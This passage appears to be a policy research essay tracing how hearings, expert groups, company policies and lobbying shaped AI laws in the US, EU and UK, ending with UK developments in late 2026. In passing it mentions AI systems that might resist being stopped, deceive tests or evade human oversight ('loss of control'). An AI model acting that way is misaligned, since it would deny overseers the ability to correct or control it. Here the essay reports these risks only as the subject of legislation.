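Rudra and colleagues built the C-QUERI dataset with software that splits each hearing transcript into individual turns of speech and labels the questions and answers. The dataset covers 1,774 committee members and 69,149 witnesses between 2003 and 2022. Overall, predicting a questioner's party from the question was only slightly more accurate than guessing, but accuracy ranged from near chance to over 70%, depending on the committee, the session, the type of hearing and whether one party controlled both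 chambers and the presidency.

Even the 70% figure needs careful interpretation, because if one party asks 60% of a committee's questions, always guessing that party would be right 60% of the time. Rudra and colleagues also found it much harder to identify the questioner's party from the witness's answer. Witnesses may therefore tell both parties much the same thing, which is mildly encouraging but doesn't show that either party used what it heard. The dataset contains only transcripts available by April 2022, so it leaves out every hearing at which senators questioned Sam Altman or Dario Amodei.

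Meghan Benton and Meg Russell of University College London tracked the recommendations of seven House of Commons select committees between 1997 and 2010. Governments accepted about 40% of them and implemented a similar share. Recommendations for small changes succeeded more often, but about a third of those for significant changes also succeeded. Agreement does not prove influence, because a committee may recommend something ministers were already planning. The figures may also miss some influence, since a minister who expects awkward questions can change a policy before the committee reports.

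None of this research follows a witness's words into a statute. To do that, somebody has to compare drafts with transcripts.

### Leach's study of six Senate hearings

Leach closely studied the Senate Judiciary subcommittee's six "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024, which produced about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She first sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented. She then marked passages in the hearings, most of them about three lines long, and grouped them into themes. Throughout, she took notes on what understandings of AI the participants shared.

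She found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up. The first is that AI will bring tremendous benefits, and the second is that its development is inevitable. The third, which she calls AI nationalism, is that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. She argues that these beliefs lead senators to treat AI's harms as worth accepting and to rule out slowing its development.

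Her most useful finding is that senators dropped qualifications that witnesses had given. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI's tools might "one day" help to address climate change and cure cancer, but that its current systems could not. In July Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", as though AI could already do what Altman had described as a future possibility. The same thing could happen to a safety claim, for instance if a witness said that a test might one day detect deception and a senator wrote a bill as though it already did.

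Leach's other example of a lost qualification is weaker. She quotes Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, but he kept the uncertainty by speaking of AI's "positive potential" and of what drug companies "could" do with it. He also mentioned turning a napkin sketch of a website into working code, but OpenAI had publicly demonstrated something very similar two months earlier. Leach doesn't count how often senators kept a witness's qualifications, so her examples show that some were lost but not how often.

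Her account of who influenced whom also conflicts in places with the order of events. She quotes William Dally of Nvidia saying the AI "genie is already out of the bottle", and then Cory Booker using "the same metaphor", but Booker spoke at the May hearing and Dally in September. She also writes that senators took up AI nationalism after industry witnesses had laid it out, citing Chris Coons's May remark about China as an example. But the industry witnesses she quotes on foreign competition, Dally and Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia, both testified later. She dates one of Dally's remarks to the May hearing, although her appendix lists him only in September.

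Senators could still have picked up these ideas from the industry before the hearings, through meetings, news coverage or earlier testimony. Her quotations show a shared vocabulary, but establishing where senators got it would require evidence from outside the hearings.

Her figures for industry witnesses are also inconsistent. She writes that they made up ten of sixteen participants, or 63%, but her appendix lists 21 people. It classes eight of them only as technology industry and two, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, as both industry and academic, which makes ten of 21, or 48%. Adding Helen Toner, William Saunders and Margaret Mitchell, whom the appendix also links to the industry, raises the share to 62%, but all three criticised how AI companies behaved. Whether the industry dominated these hearings therefore depends on whether critics who used to work at a company count as its representatives.

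Leach is open about her critical stance. She treats "AI" as partly a marketing term, and set out to investigate industry influence rather than test whether it existed. That is a legitimate way to study power, but it makes an independent reading more important. Leach is the paper's only author and reports no second coder, so it is unclear whether another reader would have found the same three themes or others, such as the senators' frequent comparisons with social media.

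She does not compare the testimony with any bill. The obvious comparison is with the framework that Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published in September 2023, which proposed licences for the developers of powerful models. The framework could support her view of the industry's influence, even though it would have regulated the industry quite heavily and Christina Montgomery of IBM had urged the senators to regulate only particular uses. Altman had asked for licences, and critics pointed out that licensing might protect OpenAI from smaller competitors.

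### Where else the words came from

Witnesses compete with many other sources of wording, some of which give legislators draft text directly. The European Commission's 52-member expert group on AI published its ethics guidelines in April 2019. Their seven requirements included human oversight, technical robustness and transparency, each of which later became the subject of an article in the AI Act. The Commission said in the memorandum introducing its 2021 proposal that the requirements for high-risk systems derive from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out.

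Legislators took the definition of AI in three laws from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Congress copied the OECD's 2019 definition almost word for word into the National AI Initiative Act. Negotiators on the EU's AI Act used the version revised in November 2023, and California's SB 53 uses a shortened form of that version. In January 2023, Michael Cohen had told MPs that "AI is the wrong concept" and had offered a narrower category. Whatever legislators thought of his argument, those who wanted their laws to fit with other countries' had a good reason to prefer the OECD's wording.

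| Earlier source | Wording or idea | Where it reappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's expert group, 2019 | Human oversight, robustness and transparency as requirements | AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 |
| OECD, 2019 and 2023 | Definition of AI | National AI Initiative Act, AI Act, SB 53 |
| Company safety policies, from 2023 | A published plan for dangerous capabilities | SB 53, RAISE Act |
| President Biden's executive order, 2023 | Threshold of 10^26 operations | SB 53, RAISE Act |
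| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "Alignment with human intent" | AI Act, Recital 110 |

Congress told NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks, and legislators elsewhere then relied on NIST's work. A Texas law of 2025, for example, offers a defence to companies that find their own violations while following NIST's guidance on generative AI. A witness who persuades Congress to give NIST a task may therefore affect a state law years later, even if no one in that state read the testimony.

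Company policies have had a more direct effect. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two months after Amodei testified to the Senate, and OpenAI published its own framework that December. When California's legislators wrote SB 53, several large developers already had such a document, so the bill could require all of them to publish one. The existing documents made the requirement easy to draft and made it hard to argue that compliance was impossible, but they also meant that the companies had largely decided what such a document should look like.

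Lobbying is harder to trace than testimony because much of it is private. CNBC, using data from the research group OpenSecrets, reported that the number of organisations lobbying the US government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to more than 450 in 2023. Senators heard only 21 people, even at their well-publicised hearings.

A company's private lobbying can also differ from its testimony. In June 2023, a month after Altman asked senators for regulation, *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken the AI Act. The company had argued in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The text the European Parliament adopted did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. This suited OpenAI, but other companies had asked for much the same thing, so the documents alone don't prove that OpenAI's lobbying caused it.

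Who drafts bills also differs between legislatures. In Congress, members' staff work with the chamber's own drafting lawyers. In California, an outside group often sponsors a bill and may supply the first draft. SB 1047's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group. In the UK, specialist lawyers draft government bills on instructions from a department, and select committees have no part in those instructions.

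An expert may therefore have more influence than their testimony does. Catelijne Muller had already served on the Commission's expert group when she testified at the European Parliament in March 2022. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had also been a member. Bengio answered senators' questions for one afternoon in July 2023, but a count of hearings would miss his later work chairing one of the working groups that wrote the EU's code of practice.

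### Two cases

The clearest link between evidence and wording is in the shutdown clause of California's SB 1047. After the state's chamber of commerce and open-source developers objected to the clause, a committee limited the shutdown duty to copies of a model that the developer controls.

Objections from outside the legislature plainly changed the clause, and all four kinds of evidence support this. The objection came before the amendment, which addresses it in similar language. The committee's staff quoted the chamber's letter in their analysis explaining the change, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, publicly mentioned the open-source community's concerns when she explained it. The chamber and the open-source developers complained about the same thing, so their influence can't be separated.

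This case offers safety researchers limited encouragement. The committee was responding to written evidence, and had settled the amendment, which narrowed the duty, before anyone spoke at the hearing. The objection was also easy to act on because it identified a specific phrase and the problem with it, whereas a witness who explains that a machine may learn to resist being stopped leaves the drafter to work out what the clause should say. Although this is the best-documented case of evidence influencing a bill's wording, the bill did not become law because Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

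Testimony seems at first to have had more influence on the robustness provisions of the National AI Initiative Act. At a House committee hearing in June 2019, Jack Clark proposed joint work on robustness. Jerry McNerney, who liked the idea, co-sponsored the bill nine months later.

But that February's executive order and the prepared statement of Frank Lucas, another of the bill's sponsors, had both mentioned robust AI before Clark spoke. The word "robust" would very probably be in the Act even if Clark had not testified.

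The Act's mention of "unexpected inputs and adversarial attacks" more plausibly came from testimony, because Greg Brockman and Clark had both described adversarial examples to the House committee. But NIST had published a draft glossary of adversarial machine learning in October 2019, five months before the bill, and a drafter could have found the term there or in any of hundreds of research papers. Clark's testimony may still have influenced the law by helping to convince McNerney that the subject belonged in the bill, but the wording can't confirm that influence on his priorities.

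### Ten years of UK evidence and no general statute

The UK has published some of the fullest evidence on AI but has passed no general AI law, partly because its committees did not at first ask for one. In 2016 the Commons Science and Technology Committee thought it was too soon for rules covering every sector. In 2018 the Lords committee on AI said that blanket regulation of AI would be inappropriate at that stage and preferred to rely on existing regulators.

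The government responded to the 2016 report on 16 January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. Ministers did not set up the standing commission the committee had recommended, but later that year they announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body with no legal powers.

The committees changed their minds about AI legislation before ministers did. In August 2023 the Commons committee called for a narrow AI bill, which the government left out of that November's King's Speech. Labour then won the 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the human rights committee in October 2025 that the UK regulated AI "only incidentally and not well". According to the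 uncorrected transcript, he had heard rumours that the government had again delayed its consultation on the promised bill. He expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with recent systems such as ChatGPT.

When the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned Kanishka Narayan, the UK minister for AI, on 25 February 2026, he defended having no general AI law (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). He said that existing laws on privacy, equality and online safety already apply to AI as they do to other technologies, and that the government prefers to find particular harms and close particular gaps. He added that the AI Security Institute could test the most advanced models before release and help developers reduce the risks.

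Chi Onwurah asked whether anyone had done the full analysis of regulatory gaps that a Commons committee had requested in 2023. Narayan replied that he had "not seen a single look that says, 'Where are the gaps on AI?'" He gave online safety as an example of a gap the government had found and acted on, and Onwurah asked for others. Narayan was confident about the parts of government he was responsible for, but could not say whether regulators elsewhere had checked. This is a serious weakness in a policy of closing gaps one at a time, because the policy works only if somebody is looking for them.

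Shami Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a dangerous system before its release. Narayan mentioned the conditions on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act and said most other rules take effect after release. Chakrabarti said three regulators had told the committee that none of them could forbid a new AI product. Asked about giving the AI Security Institute legal powers, Narayan said it already had unparalleled access to models before release. He said he had seen no reason to change its design but would keep the question under review.

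His argument about access is reasonable while companies cooperate, and a compulsory scheme might lead them to reply to the institute through lawyers instead of speaking frankly, as they do now. But a legal power would matter most when a company refuses access, and good access to willing companies is weak evidence about those cases.

Narayan credited testimony with influencing one piece of legislation. The government was seeking powers in the Crime and Policing Bill to bring more AI chatbots under online safety law, and he said bereaved parents' testimony was one reason for moving fast. He added that their experiences concerned online harm in general, not chatbots. Those drafting legislation rarely acknowledge what influenced them, but these families did not need a committee to reach Narayan, because he and the Secretary of State had met them directly.

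Backbenchers have tried to legislate without the government. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who had sat on the Lords AI committee, introduced an Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. It would have created an AI Authority to coordinate regulators and look for gaps in their powers, which is close to what Onwurah wanted. Holmes took the bill's main principles, such as "safety, security and robustness", from a government white paper rather than from the months of evidence he had heard.

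The Lords passed his bill in May 2024, but it lapsed that month when Parliament closed for the general election. He reintroduced it in March 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] 2024-26 Alert Sample* lists it under the 2024–26 session, which has since ended. A private member's bill lapses if it has not passed by the end of a session, and such a bill rarely gets enough time in the Commons without government support.

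Alex Sobel, who now chairs the human rights committee, has a bill to ban superintelligence. He sat on the committee during the inquiry in which Yampolskiy recommended a ban, so testimony may have encouraged him, but the campaign for a ban was already under way in Parliament by then. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

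### The autumn of 2026

The Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on 14 September 2026, after ten oral sessions and more than 70 written submissions, according to the UK Parliament publication. Its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), calls for an AI bill that would ban some uses outright, require advance approval for others that pose a high risk to human rights, and create a single regulator with power to impose sanctions. The committee also said that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" is not meaningful human involvement, so it had understood the problem that Michael Osborne called the "human dummy".

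*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) counts 20 recommendations. Ministers would accept about eight at the rate Benton and Russell found, but a new statute and a new regulator are large changes, which ministers accept less often.

Ministers were already moving towards a different kind of legislation. On 12 October Narayan announced that the government would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, to deal with AI risks to essential services such as hospitals. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) mentions reporting serious incidents and near misses, and "AI loss of control risk, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". That is a fair short definition of loss of control, and much better than the list in S. 2938.

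Narayan's tone changed a good deal between February and October. In February he told the committee that AI was not "some radically new magical thing" and welcomed a shift in international discussion away from "super long-term risk". In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and promised to legislate wherever necessary.

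The committee's report came four weeks before this speech, so it could have influenced the speech, but little besides the timing suggests that it did. The committee wanted a general law to protect human rights, whereas Narayan proposed additions to a cybersecurity bill. In his written statement to the Commons, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), he traced his concern about agents acting on their own to a statement he had made on 7 September, a week before the committee reported. In the speech he also referred to "extraordinary predictions" that the public had recently heard from AI companies and their employees. The July attack on Hugging Face, those public warnings and a new prime minister are all more likely causes of his proposals than the committee's evidence.

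He cited the factory inspectorate of 1833 to defend building expertise as well as passing laws. Earlier laws to protect children in mills had achieved little, he said, because the state could not enforce them. This is a good argument for having inspectors but a poor one for doing without a statute, because the Factory Act that created the inspectorate also gave inspectors the right to enter mills. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, still depends on companies letting it in.

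Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were struggling to decide how strict AI rules should be and which risks they should cover. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the newly merged Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of powers to get access to models, require incident reports and stop a model's deployment.

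The list is in effect much of the analysis that Onwurah had asked Narayan about in February, but MPs did it instead of the government. The committee also acknowledged that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside the UK's legal reach, an obstacle that British drafters cannot remove.

By then the government had tabled its amendment to the cybersecurity bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates the amendment to 19 October and describes it as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a much broader power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Smith is right, the amendment could partly close the gap in access to models that the committee identified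 a month later.

The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. Four days later, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) described the bill as still progressing through Parliament. Telecompaper reports that secondary legislation will follow after consultation with industry. Ministers write secondary legislation, and MPs can normally accept or reject it but not change its wording.
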